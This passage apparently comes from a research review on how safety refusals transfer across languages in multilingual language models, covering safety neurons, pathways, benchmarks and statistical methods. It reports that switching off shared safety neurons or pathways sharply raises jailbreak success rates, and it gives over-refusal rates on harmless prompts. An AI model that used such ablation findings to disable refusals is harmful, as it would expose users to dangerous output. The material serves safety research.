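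There are two reasons to be cautious about the Swahili results. Yang and colleagues had people check 200 of Llama's answers, and the automatic judge was right about 96.5% of them overall but only 80% of those in Swahili. Also, across sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test and then levelled off, which suggests that similarity can't help much if the model doesn't understand the request.

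### Neurons and pathways shared with English

Other researchers look for the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found their safety neurons by switching off one neuron at a time and measuring how much the model's output changed. For each language, they took the most influential 3% of neurons in each layer for harmful prompts and excluded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary prompts. Switching off the safety neurons shared with English weakened refusal in Qwen3 8B, as it did in Llama. In Qwen3 8B, the average attack success rate on MultiJail in other languages rose from 22.1% to 34.0%.

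*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to pathways, which are connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. Two neurons count as connected if their activity is more closely linked on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or if changing the first noticeably changes the second. Setting the neurons in shared pathways to their average activity on harmless prompts raised ASR on AdvBench-x, another multilingual test, from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to random pathways changed ASR by about 0.2 points. Disabling all of Qwen's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised ASR less, to 82.7%, so the intervention probably disrupts more than refusal.

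These experiments show that refusal in many languages depends on the same parts of the model. They don't show that sharing more parts would make a model safer, because disabling a shared part can weaken refusal in several languages even if more sharing wouldn't strengthen it.

Both groups also trained only the English safety neurons or pathways, less than 1% of each model's parameters. But their main training data included refusals translated into the target languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested the effect of this choice, with these average ASRs on MultiJail, in percent:

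| Model | Original | Safety neurons, English data only | Random neurons, all languages | Safety neurons, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 2.2 |

Choosing the right neurons clearly helped when the data covered all the languages. With English data alone, only Llama became safer. But when Miao and colleagues trained Gemma's English pathways on English data alone, the MultiJail ASR fell from 12.3% to 3.9%. The languages were equally similar inside Gemma before both experiments, so the opposite outcomes must have come from other differences, such as which parameters the researchers trained.

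For Qwen3, Miao and colleagues report that English-only training raised the MultiJail ASR from 15.2% to 23.4%. The starting rates for MultiJail and AdvBench-x are probably swapped, because elsewhere in the paper Qwen3 starts with a higher rate on MultiJail. If so, the MultiJail ASR rose only from 22.8% to 23.4%, so English training still didn't help.

Training did carry over to a language when researchers left out only that one. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues excluded Bengali, Llama's Bengali ASR fell from around 70% to 12.8% on AdvBench-x and 15.2% on MultiJail. In the pathway study, researchers left out each of five languages in turn, and MultiJail ASR in the missing language averaged 3.9%, compared with 10.1% before training. But these models had learned from several other languages, so the results don't show what training in English alone would have done.

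Comparisons with ordinary training need caution. Zhang, Xie and colleagues report that LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights, made Gemma much less safe on MultiJail, but their figures for Gemma and Llama are identical on both tests, which suggests a copying error. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA and pathway training both had an attack success rate of 2.5% on Gemma. On Qwen3, pathway training did far better, with a rate of 8.3% against LoRA's 24.9%.

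### Why sharing a pathway isn't enough

Miao and colleagues also derived a condition for transfer. Let L_t be the loss on safety examples in the target language. A gradient lists how steeply a loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If g_en and g_t are the gradients for English and target-language examples, one small training step changes the parameters by −η(g_en + αg_t), where η is the step size and α is the weight of the target-language data. Multiplying this change by g_t gives its approximate effect on L_t. Parameters outside the shared pathway contribute almost nothing, because the training changes only the English pathway and the target language's safety is assumed to depend only on its own. What remains is:

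change in L_t ≈ −η × ( g_t · g_en + α|g_t|² )

The first term is transfer from English. The second is the direct effect of target-language data and can never be harmful. In this invented example, all three languages share a pathway of two parameters with English, whose gradient is (3, 0), and α is 1 when the training includes target-language data:

| Target language | Gradient | g_t · g_en | Benefit from English data only | Benefit with target data added |
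|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 6 | 6η | 10η |
| B | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 4η |
| C | (−1, 2) | −3 | −3η | 2η |

English training helps language A, does nothing for B and harms C, although all three overlap with English equally. Adding target-language examples to the training improves all three, which hides the difference. Miao and colleagues therefore conclude that overlap alone can't guarantee transfer. To support their account, they show that differences in activity on the shared pathways between harmful and harmless prompts point in similar directions across languages. This evidence is related, but it doesn't measure whether the gradients agree.

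### Becoming safer without a similarity loss

Models can also become safer in more languages without training that directly rewards similarity. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a model, a student and a teacher. The student received a request only in the target language. The teacher also received the English version, with instructions to reason in English before answering in the target language. They trained the student to match the teacher's next-word probabilities. They report lower ASRs than with existing methods, including in languages they hadn't trained on. The training may still have made hidden states more similar, but it didn't require this.

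Steering doesn't require a similarity loss either. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* and in Ivanova's experiment, adding a direction to the model's activations at inference time increased refusals in low-resource languages. Refusals increased even in Bashkir, whose own refusal direction barely resembles the English one.

*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the consistency loss with a rival method in models that accept images as well as text. The rival method finds neurons that respond to harm in both text and images, and in both English and another language. It then trains only those neurons, about 0.03% of the parameters, on English safety data. The table shows average ASRs in percent for requests whose danger lay mainly in the image, in six languages.

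| Model | Original | Consistency loss | Shared neurons, English data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.8 | 10.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 24.0 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.7 | 17.2 | 8.1 |

Shi and colleagues found that training a few shared neurons on English worked better than making the languages more similar inside the model. However, all six languages have plenty of text, and the researchers were comparing their own method with someone else's. They also used harmful material in the other five languages to choose the neurons, even though they trained only on English.

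### Did safety improve most where similarity rose most?

None of these papers compares each language's rise in similarity with its improvement in safety. Bu and colleagues show similarity before and after training as heat maps averaged over 20 prompts, but they don't relate the changes to safety. Even with exact numbers, their final models would make a poor test because every language ended up with high similarity and high safety. The languages that started lowest would therefore show the largest rises in both, and a correlation between the rises would mostly repeat the one that existed before training.

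Zhang, Xie and colleagues found more shared neurons after training, and Miao and colleagues found that shared pathways grew most in languages with fewer resources. Both teams had trained their models on refusals in those languages, so learning to refuse could have caused the extra sharing rather than resulted from it.

Nepali fits the pathway account poorly. Miao and colleagues suggest that Nepali may depend more on its own safety data, because its safety direction matches the English one less closely. Yet when they left Nepali out of the training, its MultiJail ASR still fell from 13.7% to 2.9%, the largest percentage-point drop among the five languages they left out. Training on Bengali, a related language, may have helped.

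### The cost in harmless requests

LASA could cause unnecessary refusals when its classifier mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one, but Yang and colleagues report no test of this. Zhang, Xie and colleagues give only examples of harmless requests that their model still answered.

Miao and colleagues measured how often the models refused XSTest's harmless prompts. The rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. Each percentage equals a whole number of prompts out of the 250 harmless ones in the original English test, so these results probably don't measure refusals in Swahili or Bengali.

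Testing for unnecessary refusals only in English isn't enough, because their rate varies widely between languages. Neuwinger and colleagues measured them with harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Before their new safety training, Olmo 3 7B refused 10% of these requests in Chinese and 48% in Czech. The training, which included harmless examples, reduced such refusals even in languages it didn't cover. In Basque, the rate fell from 22.1% to zero for Apertus and from 22.0% to 4.9% for Llama.

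## How can internal similarity be tested against its rivals?

A fair test would put internal similarity, typological distance, genealogical distance and amount of pretraining text into one analysis, then check which improves predictions of safety transfer to new languages. None of the safety studies described so far has done this. The statistical methods are standard, but they require enough languages, including some for which the predictors give different forecasts.

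### One regression for all the predictors

The ideal data come from an experiment like the one by Krasnodębska and colleagues, who trained a copy of a model in each of 12 languages and tested every copy in all 12. A regression can then estimate how much each predictor contributes when the others stay the same:

T_st = μ + a_s + b_t + β₁I_st + β₂D_st + β₃G_st + β₄R_s + β₅R_t + e_st

| Term | Meaning | Result that would favour it |
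|---|---|---|
| T_st | Training transfer from source s to target t | – |
| μ | Average transfer | – |
| a_s, b_t | How good s is as a source and t as a target, for reasons the predictors miss | Large differences between languages |
| I_st | Internal similarity of s and t before training | β₁ clearly above zero |
| D_st | Typological distance | β₂ clearly below zero |
| G_st | Genealogical distance | β₃ clearly below zero |
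| R_s, R_t | Logarithm of the amount of pretraining text in s and in t | β₄ or β₅ clearly above zero |
| e_st | Whatever remains, including chance | – |

The coefficients are easiest to compare when each predictor is measured in standard deviations. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to the results of finished models on school maths problems in 15 languages. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in web text would raise a 50% success rate to about 68%, while the same increase in typological distance from English would lower it to about 44%.

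If the language effects a_s and b_t were unconstrained, they would fit anything that depends on one language alone, including its amount of text, and β₄ and β₅ could not be estimated. Treating a_s and b_t as random effects, like those in Da Silva and Westphall's regression, constrains them. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* used random effects for both source and target languages and still found that typological distance predicted how well grammatical mechanisms transferred.

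A study that doesn't account for differences between target languages can find patterns that come from arithmetic alone. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six small models solved examples in one language (the source) and a task in another (the target), without changing the models' parameters. Languages that did well as targets seemed to be poor sources, with a correlation of −0.93. But this pattern can appear even when the source makes no difference. Suppose scores are always 90 when the target is language A, 60 when it is B and 30 when it is C. Averaged over the other two languages, the score is 45 with A as the source, 60 with B and 75 with C, so the best target looks like the worst source. The paper's averages also leave out each language's results with itself, so much of the −0.93 could come from this effect.

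In the same study, CKA between two languages, an internal measure, correlated with performance much more strongly than URIEL similarity, an external one. This is encouraging for internal similarity, but the correlations don't control for the target language either. A language that a model knows well may have both high CKA with other languages and high scores, whatever the source language.

Language effects can also hide part of the effect of distance. In *Causal Interventions*, the languages that exchanged the most with others tended to have the smallest average distance to the rest of the sample. The regression may attribute the effect of that central position to a_s and b_t, which leaves less for β₂ to capture.

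A language that starts with few harmful answers can't improve by many points. In a full table, this limit is the same for every source paired with that target, so b_t accounts for most of it. If English is the only source, each target has just one result, so researchers need to apply a correction like the one Ivanova used for refusal directions or measure the share of harmful answers removed.

### Why 132 pairs are not 132 pieces of evidence

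Twelve languages make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of training and test language, and each language appears in 22 of them. If the Latvian training run goes badly by chance, 11 results get worse together, and an unusually hard Latvian test would worsen another 11. A standard significance test treats all 132 results as independent, so it makes chance patterns look much less likely than they are.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* shows how much the dependence between language pairs can matter. For each of the 272 ordered pairs among its 17 languages, the study took a direction for grammaticality from one language, added it to the model's hidden states in the other, and measured how much this increased the model's preference for grammatical sentences. After subtracting the effect of random directions of the same size, the benefit correlated at −0.22 with typological distance. Treating the pairs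 as independent gave p = 0.0006, which means chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about once in 1,700 tries. Accounting for the dependence gave p = 0.155, or about once in six tries.

The second figure, p, comes from permuting languages. The researcher keeps the transfer results as they are and shuffles the language names in the table of distances, so Latvian might receive all of German's distances. The shuffled table keeps its internal structure but has no connection to the results. After thousands of shuffles, p is the share that produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Shuffling the 272 distances separately would destroy that structure and repeat the original mistake.

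Permutation tests can't give very small p-values when there are few languages. Four languages have only 24 possible orders, so p can't fall below 0.04. A large number of pairs can come from a few languages, so it helps to work out how many languages there were. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) reports p < 0.001 for a correlation of 0.34 over 72 language pairs, which is the number of ordered pairs nine languages make. Even if the 72 pairs were independent, the usual formula would give a p-value of about 0.003, which is higher than the one reported.

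*The Score Is Not the Structure* reports a much stronger correlation, −0.66, between distance and how well grammaticality classifiers transferred, and this result easily survived permuting the languages. But the classifiers did no better than guessing in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, even when trained in those languages, and these were four of the five most distant languages in the sample. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Safety tests have the same problem if translation quality and comprehension decline with distance from English.

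Permutation also assumes that languages are interchangeable, which isn't quite true when a sample includes close relatives such as Hindi and Urdu. The paper suggests two stronger checks: shuffling within language families, or using a model with separate effects for source and target languages.

### When the relatives of English also have the most text

Predictors are collinear when they rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. In this invented example, a developer trains a model to refuse in English and tests it in six other languages:

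| Language | Related to English? | Pretraining text | Internal similarity to English | Harmful answers removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Much | 0.9 | 85 |
| B | Yes | Much | 0.8 | 90 |
| C | Yes | Much | 0.7 | 85 |
| D | No | Little | 0.5 | 45 |
| E | No | Little | 0.4 | 50 |
| F | No | Little | 0.3 | 45 |

Internal similarity has a correlation of 0.92 with the share of harmful answers removed, but only because it separates the three languages with a lot of text from the three with little. Within each group, the most and least similar languages did equally well, and after subtracting each group's averages, the correlation is exactly zero.

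The example can't show whether the amount of text or language family is responsible, because both predict the same results for all six languages. Testing a seventh language that is related to English but has little text would help. If safety training removed about 87% of its harmful answers, family would be the better explanation. If it removed about 47%, the amount of text would be.

Real data have this problem too. Similarity to English and amount of text varied together in both the toxicity results of Li and colleagues and the safety neurons that Liang and colleagues compared. In a study of ordinary pretraining, Harmsen and colleagues found that typological distance was significantly related to transfer by itself (p = 0.015), but not once they controlled for script, genealogical distance and geographic distance (p = 0.281).

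Collinearity also increases the number of languages a study needs. If the other predictors account for 64% of the variation in internal similarity, estimating its separate effect takes about 2.8 times as many languages as it would take to reach the same precision without collinearity.

Internal similarity could still have a causal role even if its coefficient, β₁, vanishes. More text could make two languages more similar inside the model, and that similarity could make safety training transfer. With a perfect measure of similarity, β₁ would then stay positive and the text coefficients would fall towards zero. With a noisy measure, the text coefficients would pick up part of similarity's effect, so the most accurately measured predictor has an advantage.

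### Languages and models that break the link

Enevoldsen and colleagues chose languages so that family, script and resource level wouldn't all vary together. Their Germanic languages range from English and German to Danish and Icelandic, so text varies greatly within one branch. These comparisons would be useful for safety training in English:

| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different | What it helps to separate |
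|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Afrikaans | Branch, script, much of the grammar | Dutch has far more text | Text from family and typology |
| Russian and Belarusian | Branch, script, grammar | Russian has far more text | The same, farther from English |
| Indonesian and Icelandic | Latin script | Indonesian has more text, but only Icelandic is related to English | Text from family |
| Hindi and Urdu | Branch, grammar | Script | Script from typology and family |
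| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters | Everything about the language | Script, and the amount of text in each | Script from all distances between languages |

Internal similarity could explain a difference in any of these rows, because it can vary with script and the amount of training text. The most informative languages to test are those whose similarity to English is higher or lower than their amount of training text would predict, such as a low-resource language that a model represents much like English. No database lists these languages, so researchers have to measure similarity in many languages before choosing which to test.

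Internal similarity has the best chance of predicting transfer better than typological and genealogical distances when several models are compared, because those distances are the same for every model. In the maths study, adding facts about the languages accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to a model and language. An internal measure might predict much of the remaining model-and-language variation, if it isn't just chance.

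Comparing models with different main languages can also separate the effect of training text from that of typology. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) used hidden states to predict brain activity. Predictors fitted in English kept 73% of their accuracy in French but 52% in Chinese, which is consistent with French being typologically closer to English. In the Chinese model Baichuan2, the pattern reversed. A safety version of this experiment would give the same refusal training to an English-centred model and a Chinese-centred one.

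*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) warns that larger models may both share more between languages and transfer better simply because they do everything better. A regression that pools models therefore needs an effect for each model. It should also use each model's training text where developers publish it, as they do for Apertus and Olmo. Web page counts are a rough substitute, particularly for small languages, whose pages automatic tools often mislabel.

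### Forecasting languages left out

A regression can fit its own data well and still predict poorly for a new language. Leave-one-language-out testing checks for this. With 12 languages, the researcher sets aside all 22 pairs that include Latvian, fits the regression to the other 110, and predicts the results for the 22. The researcher then repeats this for each of the other languages. Setting aside one pair at a time would make the test too easy, because the regression would still be fitted to the other 21 pairs that include Latvian.

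A researcher can test internal similarity by running the whole procedure twice, once with only text, typological distance and genealogical distance, and once with internal similarity added. If prediction errors for the held-out languages shrink clearly, internal similarity adds useful information beyond the other measures. Holding out whole language families makes the test stricter, because otherwise results for Czech can help predict those for Slovak.

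Enevoldsen and colleagues predicted a model's maths score in an unseen language with a typical error of 6 percentage points. Testing the model on ten problem templates in that language reduced the error to 4.2. Similarly, a developer who has already trained a model may learn more about its safety in a new language by testing it on a few dozen well-translated harmful requests than from any measure of distance between languages.

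Internal similarity has an unfair advantage if researchers choose the layer and measure after seeing the results. Four measures at each of 32 layers make 128 versions, and the best may look good by luck. When Harmsen and colleagues chose settings using all the languages, typological features beat simple facts such as script and family by 0.085 in the correlation between forecast and actual transfer. When they chose the settings again in each round, without the hidden language, the advantage shrank to 0.009. Researchers testing internal similarity should likewise choose the layer and measure using only the languages that aren't hidden, or fix both in advance.

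The main limit is still the number of languages. Even the advantage of 0.085, from 24 languages, had a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.41. With English as the only source language, a study needs about 50 target languages for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 between internal similarity and transfer, after adjusting for three other predictors. Related languages provide less independent evidence than unrelated ones, so the real number is higher. A study of this size is feasible, since Neuwinger and colleagues tested their models in 59 languages, but Li and colleagues had only 16 target languages.

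### When to measure similarity, and on which sentences

Researchers should measure similarity just before the safety training whose effect they want to predict. Training a model to refuse in both English and Slovak may make its internal representations of harmful prompts in the two languages more alike, because both now lead to refusal. Keeping only the harmful prompts that a model tends to refuse, as Wang and colleagues did to find refusal directions, would also make the similarity measurement depend partly on refusal, the behavior it is meant to help predict.

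The cleanest test would start from a base model with no safety training. The RefusEU experiments didn't start from one, so traces of earlier safety training could still affect those models' similarity scores.

Measuring similarity on neutral sentences and on harmful ones tests different explanations. Philippy and colleagues used ordinary sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations, while Li and colleagues used only toxic prompts. If similarity on neutral sentences predicts transfer as well as similarity on harmful ones, the cause is probably how well the model connects the two languages in general. If only similarity on harmful sentences predicts transfer, the model's representation of harm is more likely to matter, and researchers should add harmless sentences with similar wording to rule out shared vocabulary as the explanation.

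The harmful sentences used to measure similarity should also differ from those in the safety test. A badly translated request may have a hidden state unlike that of the English original, and the model's answer to it may distort the measured transfer. If both measurements use the same requests, translation errors alone could make internal similarity look like a good predictor.
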